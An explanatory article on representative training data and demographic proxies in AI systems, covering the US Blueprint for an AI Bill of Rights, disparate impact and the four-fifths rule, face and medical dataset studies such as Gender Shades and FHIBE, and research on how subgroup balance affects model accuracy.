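# Representative training data and protection against demographic proxies in AI systems

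## Representative data and demographic proxies explained

Representative training data and protection against demographic proxies are two safeguards against discrimination by automated systems, such as software that scores loan applications or ranks job candidates. Such software learns patterns from past records and applies them to new people. If the records include few people from some group, or describe them poorly, the patterns may not fit that group. If the records contain a feature that correlates with race or sex, such as a postcode, the software can treat groups differently even when it has no data on anyone's race or sex.

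The two safeguards appear together in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy white paper on how automated systems should treat the American public. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, officials at the office, announced it on 4 October 2022 as a set of five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The part on discrimination called for the "use of representative data and protection against proxies for demographic features".

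### What the Blueprint asked for

The office wanted the records behind a system to be "representative of local communities based on the planned deployment setting". If a hospital in New Mexico buys a model trained on patients in Boston, it isn't enough for the data to represent Boston, or even the whole country, well. Developers were also to review the data for bias in light of its history, and to hold enough of it to detect bias. Elsewhere the Blueprint says that data should be representative "of the task at hand", which is a different requirement. A collection of X-rays could match the local population by race and sex and still contain almost no images from the type of scanner the hospital uses. The Blueprint set no numerical threshold for either standard.

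The advice on proxies was closer to a procedure. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described proxies as attributes "highly correlated with demographic features" and told organisations to test every attribute in their data for such correlations. If they find a proxy, they should remove it and, if necessary, look for another attribute to use instead. At a minimum, they should avoid giving the proxy "undue weight" and monitor the system for discrimination. That minimum leaves organisations a lot of discretion, because many useful features correlate to some degree with a demographic group and the office did not say how much weight is undue.

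It also advised against using demographic information directly, except to test a system for discrimination or to counter it. The exception is necessary because measuring the correlation between postcode and race requires some information about race. The office wanted organisations to keep demographic data for testing separate from the data the system uses.

The Blueprint was not binding. It carries a disclaimer that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy", and it created no rights enforceable in court. *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, endorsed the principles but doubted that companies that profit from opaque systems would police themselves without enforcement. It also objected to the Blueprint's exemption for law enforcement.

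In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, which had stressed safeguards against bias, according to Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance*. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, a notice from that week, reports that the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website at the same time and credits it with a "profound influence" on state and local rules. A copy remains in the archive of the Biden White House.

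### Protected characteristics, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while other federal statutes cover age, disability and genetic information. A feature that acts as a proxy for age may therefore raise a serious issue under another law even if it raises none under Title VII.

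A demographic proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected characteristic. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights gives two examples. One lender's model, which used educational history, was much more likely to charge applicants more to refinance a student loan if they had attended a historically Black college, even after controlling for other credit-related factors. A hiring tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Both models could disadvantage a group without using race or sex as an input. The Blueprint also describes a model that more than 500 universities used to predict which students would drop out, but that model used race directly rather than through a proxy.

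American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, whose European counterpart is indirect discrimination, arises when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An employer who chooses a postcode filter to keep out Black applicants commits disparate treatment. If a model uses the same filter only because postcode helped predict an outcome in the past, the usual claim is disparate impact.

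*Select Issues* (2023), the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on hiring algorithms, breaks a disparate impact case under Title VII into three steps. The first is whether a particular practice disproportionately screens out one group, as a physical agility test might screen out women. If it does, the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another test that predicts job performance about as well with a smaller gap between groups. This last step matters more for algorithms than for paper tests because, as the EEOC noted, developing an algorithm can itself produce several versions of comparable quality. An employer that considered a less discriminatory version but rejected it may be liable for that choice. In *A Labor Day Prescription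 for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, who chaired the commission when it issued the guidance, reduces the legal question about any screening device to whether it measures what the job requires.

The word "proxy" also has two other common uses, and both cause confusion. One is for an estimate of a person's race. Many lenders and employers do not record race, so auditors estimate it from data such as surname and address to find out whether decisions harm one group more than others. People often call this estimate a proxy, but "imputed group membership" is a better name, because the estimate is used to test a system, not to make its decisions. An address may act as a demographic proxy in a lending model and also help an audit detect one. The danger is that imputed race leaks from the audit file into the model, where it would become a demographic proxy itself.

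The other use of "proxy" concerns the quantity a model predicts. A widely used health algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its developers had it predict the cost of care instead. Black patients generally had less access to care, so they had lower costs than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm rated them as less needy. The fault was in using cost as the prediction target, and it could produce this disparity even if no input stood in for race.

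### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

Deleting race or sex from the data, the obvious defence against disparate treatment, may achieve little, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In group A, 800 people live in the south of a city, and in group B, 800 live in the north. Members of A repay their loans 90% of the time and members of B 80% of the time, wherever they live. A lender deletes the group column and trains a model on area alone.

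| Area | People in A | People in B | Repaid by A | Repaid by B | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 800 | 180 | 640 | 820 of 1,000, or 82% |
| South | 800 | 200 | 720 | 160 | 880 of 1,000, or 88% |

The model predicts an 82% chance of repayment in the north and 88% in the south. Moving house would not change anyone's chance of repaying, so area has no effect of its own. It looks like a useful predictor only because it is correlated with group membership. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The repayment gap between the groups is 10 percentage points, and members of A make up 80% of the south and 20% of the north, a difference of 0.6. Multiplying the two gives the 6-point gap between the predictions.

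If the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment rate of at least 85%, everyone in the south gets a loan and nobody in the north does. The lender therefore approves 80% of A and 20% of B. It also rejects the 200 members of A who live in the north, even though they repay 90% of the time, because their neighbours' lower repayment rate brings their predicted rate down to 82%.

Deleting the column reduced the gap between the groups' average predictions from 10 points to 3.6. A model that used group membership would predict 90% for A and 80% for B, and with the same cut-off it would refuse every member of B. Without the column, the average prediction is 86.8% for A and 83.2% for B. However, a cut-off can still turn a small gap in predictions into a large one in decisions.

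Deleting area too would close the gap in this example, because the model would have no features left and would predict 85% for everyone. Real lenders hold dozens of features, and several may carry the same information about group as the one they delete. It is therefore important to measure proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recover a protected characteristic from the remaining features. In the example, someone who guessed "B" for every northerner and "A" for every southerner would be right 80% of the time.

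### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

American employers and regulators commonly measure how unequal a set of decisions is with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer hires 30% of the applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio is 30/45, or 0.67.

The employer's ratio of 0.67 is low by the convention in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and are part of the regulations of the EEOC (2024). Under the Guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one. The lender in the north and south example would also fall below this threshold, at 20/80 or 0.25, although the Guidelines apply to employment and not to credit.

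A ratio below the line raises the first question in a disparate impact case, but it does not make the practice unlawful, and the employer can still justify it. A ratio above the line proves little either, and the EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". One weakness is that the ratio ignores the number of applicants. An employer that hires 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from another also has a ratio of 0.67, but the gap is only three people and could easily be due to chance. If a large firm hires 2,700 of 5,000 applicants from one group and 3,000 of 5,000 from the other, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap of 300 people is far too big to be due to chance. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences can count when they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count when the numbers are small.

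The ratio also compares only success rates. If 90% of one group and 98% of another pass an automated screen, the ratio is 0.92, even though the first group fails five times as often. And it covers only people who apply, so an employer can score well even if its reputation or advertising keeps a group from applying. The Guidelines give this last problem as a reason to look at smaller differences in selection rates.

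Under another provision, the agencies do not usually examine the separate parts of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. An AI résumé screener with a poor ratio can therefore go unexamined if later stages make up for it.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The EEOC plans to rescind them, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that rescission would not repeal disparate impact, which is in the statute. Anyone could also still calculate the ratio of selection rates without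 the Guidelines.

### Data gaps and proxies are separate faults

Burrows says automated hiring tools shut out qualified people because their designers used data that does not sufficiently reflect all workers. Unrepresentative data can have this effect even when the model contains no proxy for group membership. Suppose a lender trains a model on 4,000 past loans, 3,800 to members of group A and 200 to members of group B. The model uses one feature, whether the applicant has borrowed before. Half of each group has, so the feature does not help predict group membership. In group A, earlier borrowers repay 95% of the time and newcomers 85%. In group B, newcomers repay more often than earlier borrowers, 85% of the time compared with 75%.

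The model pools the records, and because most come from A, its predictions mainly reflect A's pattern. It predicts 94% for all earlier borrowers and 85% for all newcomers. With a cut-off of 90%, the lender approves half of A and half of B, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0, but within B it lends to the half less likely to repay. More records from B would expose the mistake. With equal numbers from the two groups, both predictions come to 85%, and having borrowed before no longer raises an applicant's score.

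Adding records would not help in the example of the city with a north and a south. The dataset already contains every resident, the groups are equal in size, and every repayment is correctly recorded. It is fully representative of the city, yet the model still learns to give people lower scores for living in the north. Doubling the dataset to 4,000 people in the same proportions would leave the predictions at 82% and 88%.

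## How representative datasets are defined, built and documented

The lender with 3,800 records from group A and 200 from group B could fairly have called its data representative, if B made up 5% of its customers. The model still favoured the wrong half of B. *Representative* is a "foundational yet ambiguous" word, as *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) puts it, and people who build datasets use it in at least four ways:

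- Proportional data give each group the same share of the records as it has of the population.
- Sufficient data contain enough cases from every group to train a model on that group, or to measure the model's errors there.
- Data that cover the conditions of use include the cameras, hospitals, lighting and so on that people will use the system with.
- Equal data contain the same number of cases from each group, whatever the groups' real sizes.

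### A group that makes up 2% of the records

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, and 200 of them come from a minority that makes up 2% of its patients, so the records are proportional. The hospital tests a diagnostic model on all of them and finds that it is right for 90% of the minority and 90% of everyone else. With n cases and a measured accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.6 percentage points for the 9,800 other patients but 4.2 points for the 200, so the model's real accuracy for the minority could plausibly be 86% or 94%. If the hospital instead uses most of the records to train the model and keeps a fifth for testing, it has 40 minority patients to test on and a margin of about 9 points.

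The hospital needs about 865 minority patients to get the margin down to 2 points. If it keeps sampling in proportion, it will need some 43,000 records in total. Recruiting only the missing minority patients would be cheaper and would provide sufficient data, but the dataset would no longer be proportional, because minority patients would make up 8% of it instead of 2%.

A dataset with equal numbers from each group would depart further from the real proportions, which changes the overall accuracy. If a model is right for 90% of the majority and 80% of the minority, its accuracy is 85% on an equal dataset but would be 89.8% among the hospital's actual patients. The hospital can correct for this by weighting each group's result by its share of patients, but weighting can't make up for cases that nobody collected. Extra cases make the measurement more precise, though they may or may not improve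 the model.

Balancing a dataset by demographic group does not ensure that it reflects the conditions of use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives the example of skin photographs in which a ruler lies next to every melanoma. A model trained on them may learn to recognise rulers instead of melanomas. If the test photographs contain rulers too, the model will score well despite this flaw, even when the patients are carefully balanced by age and race.

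### *Gender Shades* and the composition of face datasets

The best-known case of an average hiding a small group comes from software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two photo collections that researchers used to test such software, Adience and IJB-A, which the US government had released as a geographically diverse set. They labelled one picture of each person using the six-point Fitzpatrick skin type scale, which dermatologists use, and counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. About 80% of the people in IJB-A and 86% of those in Adience had lighter skin. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so one more mistake would have raised that group's error rate by 4.5 percentage points.

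Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where most people's skin is near the light or dark end of the scale. They used the portraits to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female.

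| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience | Share of Pilot Parliaments | Microsoft error rate | Face++ error rate | IBM error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
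| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Judging by the bottom row, a buyer might have thought all three programs usable. Chance can't explain the gaps above it. The benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women, which puts the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% at about 6 points. Picture quality is a better objection, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were of similar quality to the European ones, and darker-skinned women again had by far the highest error rates. (That subset is thin in places. It has only about 27 lighter-skinned women.)

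The study is strong evidence of unequal errors, but only indirect evidence that unbalanced training data caused them. None of the three companies described its training data, and the researchers suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting as male or female that were rare in that data. The tests date from April and May 2017 and don't cover current products.

The researchers deliberately classified people by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries, change over time, and group together people who can look very different. But three of the six Fitzpatrick skin types can apply to people whom others see as white, so the scale is coarse for everyone else. The people in the portraits also had no say in their labels, since a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type and the researchers inferred sex from names, titles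 and appearance.

### Building a dataset step by step

When Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), it asked people to describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports that FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers may use it to test models, but they may train only methods that detect or reduce bias. It was built in much the same way as a training set.

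The first step in building a representative dataset is to define the population of use. For a hospital tool, this is the patients it will serve, and for a lender, it is everyone who may apply, even though the lender's repayment records cover only the people it approved. Sony's FHIBE dataset has no single population of use, because developers anywhere may test many kinds of software with it, so Sony aimed for broad coverage.

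Next the builders choose groups and intersections, which are groups defined by two or more characteristics, such as older women. Sony planned for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Each further characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Xiang and colleagues added skin tone and split ancestry into sub-regions, which produced 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. At about six photographs per person, nine images may show only one or two people. The team used only groups with at least ten people when comparing those on which models did best and worst. A developer who cares about a particular intersection has to plan for it before recruitment starts.

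Recruitment can leave gaps even in a dataset that covers many countries. For its FHIBE image benchmark, Sony hired data companies to find participants online. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) records that the project excluded residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, and required all participants to pass a short English test.

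Dataset makers should obtain people's consent before collecting their images. Makers of many earlier face datasets took photographs from the web and often treated a Creative Commons licence as permission. Such a licence covers copyright, which the photographer may own, but not the consent of the person pictured. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) recounts the retraction of a dataset that was supposed to contain only celebrities but included people who merely had an online presence. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) criticises IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset as non-consensual and argues that informed consent is meaningless unless people give it beforehand. Everyone pictured in Sony's FHIBE dataset signed a consent form, except bystanders, whom the team painted over. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. When someone does, Sony issues a new version and tells users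 to delete the old one, although it can't recall software already built with the data.

A company could also get diversity cheaply by underpaying people in poorer countries, and 71.5% of FHIBE's images come from lower-middle-income economies. Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that. The suppliers offered more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people, which may have led others to send in photographs of strangers. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. These were more likely to show people who were older, had lighter skin or had European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them changed the make-up of the dataset. The team then checked 400 of the remaining people at random, found 14 of them online and removed those as well.

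Participants in Sony's FHIBE dataset supplied their own group labels. Sony asked for pronouns, which people tend to share more openly than gender identity, and for regions of ancestry, which are more stable across borders than national categories of race. Ancestry is more useful for a global test than for a legal one, because an American employer that must compare Black and white applicants still needs the American categories. Sony also collected information on disability and pregnancy from participants willing to give it, but released only totals to protect their privacy, so an outside developer can't use FHIBE to check whether a model works worse for disabled people.

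The builders can then compare the result with a reference population. Africa has just under a fifth of the world's people and supplied 44.7% of FHIBE's images, while Europe supplied 4.4% and low-income economies 0.3%. In COCO, a much older and widely used image collection, Africa's share is about 3% and North America's 48%. FHIBE is not proportional to the world population, and its builders also missed their target of equal groups, with older people and lighter skin tones under-represented. This matters less than it sounds for a test set, because a developer can report accuracy separately for each group if the group is large enough.

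The last step is to document the dataset's gaps. A datasheet does this with a standard list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected it and what it should not be used for. FHIBE's datasheet is unusually full, but it still shows the limits of the format, because readers have to piece together who is missing. Hutiri and Hoag call the dataset "demographically balanced" near the beginning and list its imbalances several pages later. They answer the question of whether the sample is representative of a larger set by explaining which images Sony excluded.

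Building a dataset this way is expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. Together, these costs come to roughly $74 per published image, excluding the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time. GeoDE, a collection of images without people, cost $1.08 per image. At Sony's rate for raw images alone, ten million training photographs would cost more than $100 million. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build datasets this way at the scale that training requires.

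### What the tests with FHIBE found

The team ran existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face or checking whether two photographs show the same person. Performance gaps were widest between groups defined by several characteristics at once. Models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29 and on those with lighter skin or Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50 and on those with darker skin or African ancestry. There were many exceptions. For example, the face detector RetinaFace did worst on people of African ancestry with fairly light skin and he/him pronouns, while another detector, MTCNN, did best on people with the same ancestry and skin type but she/her pronouns.

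FHIBE also has labels for hair, pose and lighting, so the researchers could often find a more specific cause than group membership. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They proposed making the models better at handling different hairstyles. Collecting more photographs of women would make sense if the group were too small, but collecting more data from marginalised groups can add to the surveillance that some of them already face.

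Testing fairness on a single benchmark can be misleading. Software that detects people was more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET, another collection built for fairness tests. For at least one detector, the difference in accuracy seemed to depend largely on how much of the body was visible. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone among images showing most of the body. Both collections include people with many skin tones, so the results probably differ more because of poses and camera angles than because of who is in the pictures.

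The researchers also tested two older models that link images with text. When they asked BLIP-2, one of the two, what crime the person in a photograph had committed, it gave toxic answers more often if the person had African or Asian ancestry.

Image datasets collected with consent are less realistic than scraped ones, because people who submit photographs of themselves tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera. FHIBE is more visually varied than the other consent-based datasets in the comparison but less varied than the scraped ones, and models did better on it than on scraped images in many tasks. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model works on a crowded street.

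### Health data

Hospitals usually build datasets from treatment records rather than by recruiting people, so people who struggle to get treatment are missing or have incomplete records. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a tool for detecting acute kidney injury that worked less well for women because of the sex imbalance in its training data. The paper sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Eighteen recommendations are for those who compile health datasets and eleven are for those who use them.

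Compilers should list the groups in the data, name any they know are missing and explain why. They should also report how often a characteristic is recorded as "unknown" or "other". If a hospital has no ethnicity on file for 15% of its patients, a group recorded as 2% of patients could make up anything from 2% to 17%. Users of the data should decide in advance which groups a tool might harm, and report its accuracy for each with a margin of error. They should then look for other groups on which the tool does badly.

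A dataset can include the right proportion of patients from each group and still misrepresent some of them if the measurements are wrong. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip, overestimate it in people with darker skin, which makes these patients look healthier than they are. Alderman and colleagues therefore want dataset compilers to record which devices produced the data.

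Demographic categories are hard to reconcile when combining records from several countries. Caste or tribe may matter more than race in some places, and merging local categories into broader ones can make a group disappear from the data. Compilers are advised to explain any such change and, if possible, keep the original labels. Labels can also endanger patients, since in some countries a record of sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. In such cases, compilers should publish totals instead of individual labels, which protects patients but prevents others from testing a tool on that group.

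In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA similarly asks companies that want to sell medical devices containing AI to explain how their training and test data represent the people the device is intended for. The explanation should cover disease severity, equipment and clinical sites as well as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the agency suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites for clinical validation. It is wary of foreign data because patients and medical practice may differ from those in the United States. A dataset with patients from dozens of countries could therefore be a poor fit for a device meant for American patients.

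The draft's section on representativeness sets no minimum number or share for any group. A company that lacks demographic information can explain why and justify using the data anyway. That is reasonable for a rare disease with few records, but it leaves a lot to the individual reviewer's judgment.

### How often publishers describe who is in the data

Advice on documenting datasets has multiplied. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, a review of published recommendations, found only one relevant paper from 2015 and a steep rise after 2018. Practice seems to lag well behind. Among 27 image datasets used for fairness tests, Xiang and colleagues found only four whose makers mention obtaining consent, and one whose makers disclose what collection cost. The makers of seven well-known datasets had withdrawn them, typically without a clear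 reason. COCO, VQA2.0 and MIAP, three datasets with especially detailed image labels, contain little demographic information, none of it from the people pictured.

Alderman and colleagues conclude from several earlier reviews that most health datasets come from a few countries. They say demographic details are so poorly recorded that nobody can tell how well the data represent different groups, but they don't give a percentage. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a device's label would give buyers some of the information they need, including study sites, sample size and accuracy for important subgroups. The draft isn't binding, unlike Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which sets legal requirements for the data used for high-risk systems. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority planned guidance.

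## When balancing the data helps a group

A developer who knows which groups a training set contains can change the mix. A group's share of the set is called its subgroup allocation. If a hospital has the budget for 10,000 records and takes 1,000 of them from a minority group, that group's allocation is 10%. Raising it to 30% means including 2,000 fewer records from other patients, so the hospital needs to know how much the minority group would gain and how much everyone else would lose.

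### A scaling law for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a group's error when m of the n training records come from that group:

error ≈ σ² × m^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Only the group's own records can reduce the σ² term of the error. The exponent p sets how fast this term shrinks. If p is 0.5, quadrupling the group's records halves it. The τ² term shrinks with every extra record, whichever group it comes from, because some of what a model learns applies to everybody. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the total number of records stays fixed, changing each group's share affects only the σ² term, so a group with a small σ² or a p near zero gains little from a larger share.

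Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and got very different exponents. In one dataset, a model classified photographs of animals and vehicles by whether the subject moves by air or by land. The exponent for animals was 0.47 and vehicle pictures hardly improved accuracy on animals, so five times as many animal pictures would roughly halve the error on animals. In US census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the exponent for women was 0.018, so five times as many women would cut that part of their error by only about 3%. These estimates are uncertain, and the researchers warn against taking them literally.

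The formula also gives the mix with the lowest error across the whole population. If the groups differ only in size, each group's best allocation is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. Its share of the data is larger than its share of the population because a group's first records reduce error the most, and a small group sampled in proportion to its size would have fewer records.

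When the researchers varied each group's share of the data but kept the total fixed, overall error in a set of skin images rose sharply once less than 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 or over. Across the middle of the range, overall error hardly changed in any of the five datasets, though error within individual groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often shift data towards the group with the most errors without raising overall error much.

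Developers who can't collect new data can resample or reweight what they have. Resampling discards records from large groups or repeats those from small ones. Reweighting, which Amsterdam tried on a welfare model, makes each mistake on a small group count for more during training. If 200 records count five times each, they influence the model as much as 1,000 would, but they still describe only 200 people. Rolf and colleagues found that these methods helped most when a group's share of the data was tiny, and that starting with a better mix of groups helped more. On book reviews, reweighting increased the error.

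They also tested whether a small pilot sample could show how to allocate a larger one. From 5,000 book reviews, half about history and half about fantasy, they estimated the best mix for the next batch. On average, that mix did better for the worse-off genre than equal or proportional shares, without raising overall error. But a pilot is a poor guide to a much larger collection. For a batch of 40,000, ten different pilots recommended shares for the same genre that ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

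### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran a broader version of the experiment. They used coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or harmless. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random sample and then trained it further (fine-tuning) on 11 sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did this nine times for each way of dividing the data, using three starting models and three random draws.

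The researchers summarised the results by fitting a straight line to accuracy on a group against that group's share of the fine-tuning data. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group is about 14 percentage points higher when the group supplies all the data than when it supplies none. Slopes in the three real-world datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives averages over the two groups in each division, from the runs in which the researchers retrained the whole model.

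| Dataset | How the data were divided | Change in accuracy from 0% to 100% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Female or male | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Male or female | 5.8 |
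| Skin lesions | At random | −1.0 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 |
| Comments | Mentions race or not | 3.7 |
| Comments | At random | 0.8 |

Random divisions should make no difference, so a change of a point or less in the skin and comment data is probably noise. The X-ray model did about equally well on women whether it was fine-tuned only on women's X-rays or on none of them. Sex did matter for skin lesions, so a developer can't assume demographic balance is always irrelevant.

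Alloula and colleagues then tested three common beliefs about which groups benefit: those that were scarce in the original training data, those on which the model started out badly, and those with a very uneven split between positive and negative cases. None consistently predicted the gains. Patients with support devices, for example, were scarce in the original X-ray data, yet adding images of them did not reduce the model's error. Low starting accuracy was correlated with larger gains in the X-rays (0.52) and the comments (0.93), and an uneven split was also strongly correlated with the gains in the comments. Neither predicted the gains for skin lesions. Poor initial accuracy is therefore reasonable but limited evidence that a group needs more data.

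### The latent separation hypothesis

The researchers' explanation is based on how the model represents each group. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, and the last layer bases the prediction on that list. If X-rays of sick men and sick women produce similar lists, what the last layer learns from the men also works for the women, but if the lists differ, the model needs examples of both. According to the latent separation hypothesis, a group's allocation matters more the further apart the groups' representations are.

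In the digit experiment, the model classified red and green digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, so red and green digits had similar representations, and a model fine-tuned on one colour performed well on the other. The representations of digits below five and digits from five up were about twice as far apart as those of the two colours, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply when the training data contained few of its digits. Both ways of dividing the data had the same group sizes, starting accuracy and class balance, so nobody could have predicted this difference from any of the three common beliefs.

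Alloula and colleagues measured separation with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The researchers compared only cases with the same true answer, such as sick men with sick women, so that a difference in the groups' illness rates would not count as separation.

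They also proved that when two models are fine-tuned on different mixes of the groups, their accuracy on one group differs by at most twice the distance between the groups, plus the difference in the models' overall accuracy. If the distance is 0.05 and overall accuracy differs by 1 point, accuracy on the group can differ by no more than 11 points. The theorem assumes that only the last layer changes while the representations stay fixed, that the two training sets differ only in the groups' shares, and that both models are tested on the same data. Under these assumptions, groups that are close together can't be very sensitive to allocation, but the theorem doesn't imply that groups that are far apart are sensitive to it.

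The limit is loose as a guarantee. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, no average change in the three real-world datasets exceeded 2 points. They also estimated the distance for one number in the list at a time and averaged the results, which can miss differences that appear only when the numbers are considered together. In small samples the estimate is too high, and even random halves of the skin data seemed to be more than 0.25 apart.

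The better evidence for the hypothesis is that separation correlated with sensitivity in all three real-world datasets, including when the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch. They also trained an X-ray model to keep groups closer together. This removed its sensitivity to allocation, which had been only 1 point, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. A model that much less accurate may learn less from any data, so although the result fits the hypothesis, I don't think it shows that separation affects sensitivity.

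In a case study on data selection, researchers used two large models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each already trained on more than a million medical images. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far apart the groups were. Groups defined by imaging conditions, such as view and scanner type, were furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers predicted that balancing the data by view and scanner would help most. Doing so raised average accuracy on those groups by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital in this position would do better to collect X-rays from more kinds of equipment than to balance the numbers of men and women.

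This advice has limits. "White or non-white" is a crude division that could hide a smaller group that would benefit greatly from balancing, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use their findings as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups. The advice also doesn't apply to test data. Even if extra records of minority patients would not improve a model, the hospital needs several hundred to find out whether the model works for those patients.

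### Why rebalancing worked in other studies

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They measured accuracy on the group for which a model was least accurate. This accuracy, averaged over four standard benchmarks, rose from 73.5% to 78.8% when they cut every group to the size of the smallest, and to 78.4% when they reweighted the groups instead. It rose from 61.3% to about 72% on a set of online comments.

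Their groups, however, were combinations of a trait and the correct answer. One benchmark asks whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. In the training data, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can score well by treating a feminine face as a sign of blond hair. It then fails on blond men. Cutting blond women, other women and other men to 1,387 photographs each, to match the number of blond men, leaves only about 5,500 of 163,000 photographs, but sex no longer predicts hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 79.7% to 85.6%.

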